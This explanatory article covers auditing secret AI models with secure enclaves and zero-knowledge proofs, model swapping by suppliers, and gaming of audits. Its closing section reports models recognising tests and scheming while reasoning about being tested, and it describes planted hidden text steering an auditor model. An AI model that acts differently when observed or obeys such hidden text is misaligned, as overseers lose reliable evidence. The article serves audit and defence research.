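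- **Use.** A new enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. A customer who sends a question gets an answer with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

The company hides its weights from both the auditor and the cloud provider. The auditor hides the test code and data from the company but agrees on them with a regulator beforehand. In the insurer's case, the hospital group could keep the signed statement for every refused claim and later show which version of the model had refused it. The insurer also couldn't see the score before deciding whether to publish it. If the insurer controlled the machine, it could switch the machine off early, but only without knowing the result.

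Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model with 8 billion weights, each rounded to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from chatbot users, a small share of which try to get round the model's safeguards). For comparison, they ran the same rounded model on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and a more precise version on a graphics chip (GPU).

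| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave barely changed the answers or the speed, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the cost came from running a language model without a GPU. The paper puts the total at 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without the enclave. Based on the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

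The MMLU score also depended on how the scoring code treated answers it couldn't read. Counting them as wrong gave 51.4%, and leaving them out gave 57.4%. A chip would sign either figure, so the hospital group would have to know which rule the code applied.

### A test of Google's Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* described a small trial with staff of Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used an open model, GPT-2, in place of Anthropic's own, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

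In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased safety prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

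Both sides may have secret code as well as secret data. Google might not want to show how it runs the model, and an evaluator might not want to show how it scores answers, but each needs to know that the other's code won't leak its files. Trask and colleagues let either side hide part of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list. These functions might add or multiply tables of numbers but couldn't send anything over a network.

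Google both supplied the model and ran the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them. In this trial, the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from Google, which physically controlled the machine, so they depended on the chip makers to keep it out. The insurer and its auditor could do better by renting from a cloud provider with no stake in the contract.

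### Code that reaches a model nobody sees

The usual levels of access assume that whoever tests a model also sees something of it. In an enclave, the auditor's code can have more access to the model than the auditor does. For example, a program that could read the insurer's weights might calculate which parts of a claim push the model most strongly towards refusal, and release only the three most influential billing codes. The auditor would learn that the billing code for home nursing counts against patients, a finding that normally requires white-box access, without seeing the weights.

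Dividing auditors into those who saw the model and those who never did is therefore too simple. If an auditor's code queried the model inside an enclave, the auditor has not done a metadata audit, even though its staff receive only a signed result. A compliance platform that later receives that result and checks the signature is doing a metadata audit, but with much better evidence than a figure that somebody typed into a form.

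People with access can still do things that their code can't. Suppose the enclave reports 61 errors in 1,000 claims when the auditor expected about 40. An auditor with an ordinary account would read the 61 decisions and look for a pattern. If the enclave releases only totals, the auditor has to guess at a pattern, write a program that counts errors by age or treatment, and get the insurer to approve it. PySyft, the OpenMined software that ran the Gemini trial, runs code only with both sides' consent. The insurer may reasonably refuse, since each extra answer could help a fraudster. METR's investigators at OpenAI corrected their reading of "PHASEONE" only on a second visit, and a program written after the first would have repeated the mistake.

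### Evidence about a single decision

An enclave can also document individual decisions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. If applicants could see the model and the scoring rubric, they could write for the model instead of proposing better research. But they need evidence that the agency applied the declared rubric to the file they submitted.

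For each application, the enclave would sign a bundle containing:

- the hash of the submitted file
- the hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read
- the measurement of the model and rubric
- the model's scores and comments
- a time stamp

An appeals board could compare the measurement with a list of approved versions that the agency published in advance. A human panel would still decide who gets the money. The proposal is a design, and Bicakci reports no measurements of its speed or cost.

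The cleaning step removes hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page telling the model to award full marks, and records anything suspicious. It runs outside the enclave, so the board has to repeat it to check that nothing else disappeared. The same is true of the insurer's scanner, which stops after ten pages. The hospital group could confirm that the first hash matches the complete file it sent, but to find out that the surgeon's letter was missing, it would have to repeat the scan and read the resulting text.

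According to Bicakci, a bundle shows that the approved model processed the file, but a biased rubric would still produce biased scores, and they would be properly signed. An agency that keeps its own list of approved versions has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

### An auditor in a box

An auditor could recover some of the flexibility of a human reader by putting a language model inside the enclave to read the company's documents. Developers have built an open-source prototype of such an "auditor in a box". Both sides sign a plan that specifies the data, the prompts and code that will process it, and what the box may release, which can be as little as a yes or no. The insurer's auditor might have the box read a year of claims managers' emails and report only whether anyone mentioned a second model for expensive claims.

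The prototype can run example plans from start to finish, but its developers admit several problems. Both sides have to agree on the exact prompts, which takes as much negotiation as a contract, because small changes in wording can change the answer. The model will also sometimes raise a false alarm, which the insurer could appeal by giving the box more context or proposing a narrower question. A public record would list failed appeals to stop the insurer from trying new versions until one passes.

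Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Because the model is open, the insurer can download a copy and test sentences until it finds one that, hidden in an email, makes the model answer "no". The developers suggest trying to detect such text and taking legal or other action against a company caught planting it.

The insurer could also leave the incriminating mailbox out of the data. The developers again rely on people to guard against this. An evaluator with wide access inside the company would decide which questions to ask and connect the box to the right data. The evaluator would then return from time to time to check that the box was still connected and to look for new questions.

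### What has to be trusted

Both sides have to trust the chip maker to design the enclave properly and protect its keys. If a chip's signing key leaked, whoever had it could sign a report of an audit that never happened. A report the insurer had logged before the leak would still be good evidence, unless someone had secretly obtained the key earlier. The maker also keeps the lowest layers of software secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that these layers are identical for all customers, which makes it hard to target a particular audit. The Attestable Audits prototype relied on a single company, Amazon, for both the secure hardware and the cloud.

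Researchers have broken the protections of several commercial enclaves. Mistakes in the software inside an enclave can also undo the chip's protection. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed a WhatsApp service that uses enclaves to process private messages and found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

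The strength of the evidence also depends on who physically controls the machine. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces signed evidence about how a company trained, tested or used a language model. They checked the protocol with a formal verification tool but excluded physical attacks on the hardware. Evidence from an enclave in the insurer's own server room is therefore weaker than evidence from one in a neutral data centre.

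Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves. This would make the result more reliable but put the insurer's and the auditor's secrets at greater risk. Suppose there are three enclaves, each with an independent 5% chance of having been broken. An attacker could fake the result on all three in only 1 in 8,000 cases. But one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights or the test claims, and the chance of that rises from 5% with one enclave to about 14% with three.

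The hospital group also has to trust the test code. If a faulty script counts unfinished decisions as correct, the chip will sign the wrong error rate. The insurer has the strongest motive to find mistakes that make the model look worse than it is, but it can't find them in code that is kept secret from it. The regulator in Attestable Audits could catch such mistakes if it has staff who can read the code.

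### Enclaves compared with proofs

Estimates of how much an enclave slows down a model vary with the hardware and settings. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that individual requests took roughly 21% to 30% longer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-chosen settings, and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for a confidential computing company, and they tested speed but not security.

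Their tests included a model with 397 billion weights running on eight GPUs. This weakens the claim in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that limited memory and slow speed make running large models entirely inside enclaves impractical. Producing signed evidence about a test takes extra time, which Chantasantitam and colleagues put below 11% for common operations.

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
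|---|---|---|
| Speed | From about 1% to 40% slower on recent GPUs | Often thousands of times slower than running the model |
| Cost | Slightly more GPU time, plus the work of agreeing on software | Heavy computing for every proof, but cheap to check |
| Who can read the auditor's test claims | Only the auditor and the enclave | The company that runs the model |
| Main assumptions | The chip maker, its keys, the enclave's software and whoever controls the machine | The cryptography and the proof software, and in some systems an honest participant in the setup |
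| If the protection fails | Someone may fake results or steal the weights and test claims | A false result may pass, but the weights normally stay with the company |

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive and presents enclaves as the efficient alternative, but that depends on the size of the model. Proofs are quick enough for a very small claims model, and with them the hospital group wouldn't have to trust a chip maker. Even for a large language model, an annual audit could allow for the few days of computing that zkLLMPoT's estimate implies, so the choice may depend more on the test claims than on speed. An auditor that wants to reuse the test claims should choose the enclave, because a proof would require showing them to the insurer. If the auditor plans to publish them anyway, it can ask for a proof.

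## Does a valid proof show how the model will behave in use?

If the insurer saw the auditor's test claims before committing to its model, a zero-knowledge proof about those claims can be valid and still give the hospital group almost no information about next month's decisions.

The proof covers a fixed list of claims, but the hospital group cares about the claims its patients will file over the coming year. In statistical terms, the list is a sample and the future claims are the population it is supposed to represent. A low error rate on the sample is good evidence of a low error rate in the population only if nobody fitted the model to the sample.

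### Certified at 99%, right less than 30% of the time

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, measured how far a model's certified accuracy can differ from its accuracy on new cases. In their opening example, an auditor wants to know whether an insurance company's secret claims model is accurate. The researchers played a dishonest company that knew the audit dataset before committing to a model. They certified a model at over 99% accuracy on that dataset, but it scored under 30% on new cases from the same population, compared with about 50% for approving or refusing claims at random.

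The company in this experiment doesn't break any cryptography. Its proof is true, because the committed model really does score 99% on the audit dataset. The commitment also ensures that customers get the model that passed, but that model is bad. Adding a proof of training wouldn't help, because the company chooses the training data.

Luck and colleagues got the same kind of result for audits of fairness and privacy, and common statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not detect a problem. Their formal proofs cover only decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. They have preliminary evidence for neural networks, so nobody yet knows how large the gap could be for the kind of language model an insurer might rent.

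Companies often know the test in advance. Many published designs for cryptographic audits use public datasets. According to Luck and colleagues, firms that audit a company's model typically show the company the test data, and nothing ensures that the model is finished by then. An honest insurer could benefit by accident if its engineers downloaded a public set of claims to improve the model and the auditor later tested it on the same set.

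Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six of them at least partly exposed.

- **Exposed (three).** In one, the company itself supplies the test cases and the model's answers. Another relies on the company to be honest about its training data. The third proves that the company used a privacy-protecting training method, but not that the data were suitable for it.
- **Exposed if the test data are public (three).** These schemes prove accuracy. Their designers don't say when the company first sees the test cases, but they do suggest using public datasets.
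- **Resistant (three).** One scheme can fall back on the questions that customers actually ask. Another certifies the fairness of each answer separately, and so offers no guarantee before the model goes into use. In the third, which Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed in 2022, the company commits to its model and the customer commits to a test set. Both pay a deposit, and only then does the customer reveal the test. A company that can't prove the accuracy it claimed loses its deposit.

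Even the resistant schemes certify only the cases they cover. To draw a conclusion about other cases, an auditor also needs some statistics.

### Commit, then sample, then prove

Luck and colleagues' repair puts the steps of the audit in a fixed order.

1. The insurer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n claims at random from the population and only now sends them to the insurer.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on those claims is within the pass mark.
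4. The auditor checks the proof and passes or fails the model.

zkLLMPoT uses the same order. Luck and colleagues also calculate what a pass implies about claims the auditor didn't sample.

The insurer fixed its model in step 1, so it can't fit the model to the sample, and the sample works like an opinion poll. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the error rate measured on n random claims differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2nδ²).

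The auditor starts with a limit, which Luck and colleagues call t. It sets the pass mark slightly higher, at t + δ, so that bad luck in the draw rarely fails a model that meets the limit. After a pass it may conclude only that the true rate is at most t + 2δ. The same inequality covers both possible mistakes:

- A model with a true rate of t or less fails only if the sample overstates its rate by more than δ.
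- A model with a true rate above t + 2δ passes only if the sample understates its rate by more than δ.

With a limit of 5%, the insurer's audit could use either of the two sample sizes that Luck and colleagues suggest.

| | 10,000 claims | 40,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Margin δ | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The auditor accepts a measured error rate of up to | 7% | 6% |
| After a pass, the true error rate is at most | 9% | 7% |
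| Chance of each kind of mistake | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

In the first column, 2nδ² is 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, and 2e^(−8) is about 0.0007. The second column also gives 8, because halving the margin takes four times as many claims.

The hospital group might not expect a model that passed an audit "against a 5% limit" to err on as many as 9% of claims. If the group wants to be sure of 5%, the auditor has to lower all the figures. With 40,000 claims, the auditor could set the limit at 3% and the pass mark at 4%, and a pass would then mean a true error rate of at most 5%. But an insurer whose model has a true error rate of exactly 4% would pass only about half the time, even though the model meets the hospital group's requirement.

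Luck and colleagues consider these sample sizes practical, since many datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. Samples this large are less practical when a person has to decide each case. At fifteen minutes a claim, 10,000 claims take 2,500 hours and 40,000 take 10,000 hours, about a year's work for five people.

The auditor needs far fewer claims than Hoeffding's inequality requires, because the inequality covers any true error rate, including rates near 50%, where samples vary most. Samples vary much less when the rate is between 5% and 9%. An exact calculation for those rates shows that about 2,000 claims are enough for the first column and about 6,200 for the second, with the same 0.001 limit on each kind of mistake. The first audit would then take 500 hours of reading.

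Luck and colleagues also give a fairness version, which compares how often a model approves claims from two groups. The auditor accepts a measured gap of up to t + 2δ and may conclude that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. The chance of each mistake is at most 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of claims from the smaller group. For example, if the auditor draws 10,000 claims each from men and women, with a limit t of 5 percentage points and a margin δ of 2, it accepts a measured gap of up to 9 points and may conclude that the true gap is at most 13. Nobody has to work out the correct decisions, so this audit needs almost no human reading.

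The smaller group determines how much the auditor can conclude. If patients over 85 file 1% of claims, a random sample of 10,000 includes only about 100 of theirs. The formula then gives an upper bound of 3.7 on the chance of a mistake, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The auditor would have to sample more claims from that group.

### Who defines the population

The calculation takes the population as given, but somebody has to choose it, and the insurer has an interest in the choice.

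Suppose the insurer hands over 200,000 past claims and lets the auditor draw 10,000 of them after the commitment. The steps are in the right order, but the insurer already knew every claim that could be drawn. The guarantee covers only those 200,000 claims, so a model that did very well on them and very badly on new claims would pass.

Sampling claims that arrive after the commitment is safer. If the insurer commits on 1 March, the auditor can sample from the claims filed in March and April, which nobody could have seen in February. An insurer that decides 10,000 claims a month would reach the larger sample sizes slowly, but 2,000 is only a fifth of one month's claims. The auditor also needs a complete list to draw from, which only the insurer has, since the hospital group's list covers only its own bills.

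Even a well-chosen population can change. Suppose the model's true error rate in March is 4%, and from July a tenth of all claims are for the newly covered drugs, and the model gets 60% of those claims wrong. The overall error rate rises to 9.6%, above the 9% that the auditor could rule out in March, although the insurer hasn't changed the model and the proof is still valid.

### Why the auditor can't reuse the test

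Once the insurer has seen the claims in step 2, it could train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new claims for every later version and for any retest of a model that failed. If the insurer releases four versions a year and the auditor tests each on 2,000 new claims, people have to spend 2,000 hours a year working out the correct decisions.

Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to gathering fresh data. The auditor can hide the data during the audit with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Or it can audit continuously, using the claims customers actually send. A secure enclave would also hide the data. Hidden claims still become less reliable as a test when they are reused, though more slowly than visible ones. If the insurer could submit a hundred slightly different versions of its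 model and see each score, it could keep the one that happened to do best on those claims.

### Why privacy doesn't fit

The repair doesn't work for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's record has little influence on the finished model. An insurer might want to prove to patients that its model has this guarantee if they worry that it could reveal their medical histories.

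An auditor can estimate an error rate by sampling claims, but privacy depends on how the company trained the model and on the training data the company chose. The existing proof shows that the company followed a privacy-protecting training method. It can't show that the data meet the assumptions behind the privacy guarantee, for instance that one patient's history doesn't appear in many separate records.

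The auditor could instead attack the model by trying to work out whether particular patients' records were in the training data. Luck and colleagues note that such tests often need a lot of computing, which makes them hard to build into a proof. They suggest that each person could sign their own record, so the company could prove that every training record came from a different person. They don't know how to do this efficiently and leave it for future work.

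### Is the audited model the one in use?

An insurer could follow all the steps correctly and then decide claims with another model. If it rents its model, the supplier could make the switch without telling the insurer. Suppliers have a motive, since a smaller or compressed model costs less to run.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a customer who sees only the answers could detect a model swap. They focused on swaps to a version compressed by rounding the model's weights, and most of the detection methods they tested failed.

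- **Style.** Programs that learn to recognise a model's writing had about 50% accuracy at telling a compressed model from the original, no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98% for models from different families.
- **Asking.** Models that are asked who they are usually name their family and developer but can't reliably give their size or say whether they are compressed. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked.
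- **Exams.** On MMLU, the set of exam questions, one model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% in its original form and 77.8% after compression.
- **Statistical comparison.** This method compares a batch of answers from the supplier with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. It had some success with large models, but when the supplier used the compressed version for only 20% of answers, the test raised the alarm no more often than it would by chance.

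Substituting a compressed model that gives nearly the same answers would hardly change the insurer's error rate, but swapping models only for some inputs is more dangerous. Cai and colleagues describe a supplier that recognises well-known test questions, answers those with the genuine model and uses a cheaper one for everything else. An insurer could likewise use the genuine model only for claims that came from the auditor's account.

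Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in the probabilities that a model assigns to each word it produces. But many suppliers don't release these probabilities, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison. A revised version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, however, calls methods that rely only on software "fundamentally unreliable" and concludes that ordinary variation between runs defeats the probability checks too. Cai and colleagues see secure enclaves as the most robust solution. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, an enclave reduced throughput by less than 3%, although the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive.

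In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, one Google model scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

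Zhang and colleagues caution that such a check supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that accuracy can drop for other reasons. Their results don't apply to official suppliers, but they show the risk to an insurer that buys access through a cheap intermediary after its auditor has tested the model through the official channel.

Detection has improved since 2025. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a test whose queries don't look like an audit, so a supplier has trouble spotting them and routing them to the genuine model. Two papers from October 2026 address suppliers that swap only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model. The company reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few queries.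 *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of the answers came from another model, and its experiments cover 16 models. If these results hold up, a supplier that swaps 20% of its answers could no longer count on going undetected.

An auditor running these tests needs something to compare the answers with. Zhu et al. run an authentic copy of the model themselves, which an auditor can do only if the weights are public. If the insurer trained its own model and keeps it secret, nobody outside the insurer has a copy.

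### A proof with every answer

If the insurer attaches a proof to each decision, the hospital group doesn't have to guess from patterns in thousands of answers whether the insurer is using the certified model. In the full process that Luck and colleagues describe, the auditor certifies a commitment to the model, and the insurer later proves to each customer that the committed model produced the customer's answer. A single refusal without a valid proof is enough to start a dispute.

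After the model passes an audit on 10,000 claims, the hospital group knows that the certified model errs on at most 9% of claims like those in the sample. The proofs show that the same model decided the group's bills, but not that any particular decision was right.

Cai and colleagues mention only "substantial overhead" for zero-knowledge proofs and give no cost per answer. At the speed estimated for zkLLMPoT, and if a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, a proof for a one-page claim would cost 11 cents or more, and proofs for 10,000 claims a month would cost at least about $1,100. An insurer could probably afford this for decisions worth thousands of dollars each, and a patient can usually wait two more minutes. A company could not afford it for a chatbot that answers millions of trivial questions a day.

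The insurer could save money by proving only the decisions that the hospital group challenged. It would sign each decision at the time, along with the commitment to the model, and the group would later choose which ones to challenge. If the insurer had used another model for 5% of the group's claims, 100 random challenges would expose the substitution more than 99% of the time. The group could also challenge the refusals it found most suspicious. The insurer would have to keep each input and the exact model version until the deadline for challenges passed.

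### Models that recognise a test

Even if the insurer is honest, its model might behave differently during the audit than in use. Large language models can often detect that a conversation is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records one at a time and answered up to five questions about whether each came from a test. For a random pair of one test record and one real record, the test record was rated as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

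A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted, or act on the thought. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests, but they summarise evidence on the other two questions. Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures probably underestimate how often the models noticed a test, since a model can notice one without mentioning it. In other studies, when researchers changed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the models' behaviour on safety tests also changed.

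*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Other evidence suggests that most models don't change their behaviour much when they believe they are being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared how readily 25 models complied with requests when they believed they were being observed and when they didn't. Compliance differed by more than one percentage point in only five models. A 2026 study found that models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. This is reassuring about the average model, but an auditor has to judge one particular model and doesn't know in advance whether it belongs with the five or the other twenty.

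Any kind of audit can be misled by a model that behaves unusually well during tests. A metadata auditor reads scores that may reflect this behavior, and an auditor with black-box access may collect the same unrepresentative answers first-hand. A zero-knowledge proof can correctly show that the committed weights produced those answers, and an enclave can sign them, but neither shows that the model will behave the same way in use. An auditor with white-box access can also suppress the model's internal signals that it is being tested and run the test again. Code inside an enclave could do the same without showing anyone the weights.

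The commit, sample, prove procedure offers some protection. Once the insurer has committed to a model, the model can treat test claims differently only if something in its input differs. If the auditor draws real claims at random and they reach the model in the same format, with the same instructions and through the same channel as any others, nothing in the input marks them as tests. Fifty invented claims for a rare disease, all written in the same tidy style, would be much easier to tell apart from ordinary claims.

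Auditors of the most capable models can rarely test them on a random sample of real cases. They want to know whether a model would deceive its developer or help with an attack, and few real opportunities for either exist. So they have to build artificial scenarios, often ones where the model acts as an agent and uses tools. Models may find these tests the easiest to recognise. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best score for telling tests from real use was 0.83 overall but 0.95 for agent tasks. Guessing would score 0.5.
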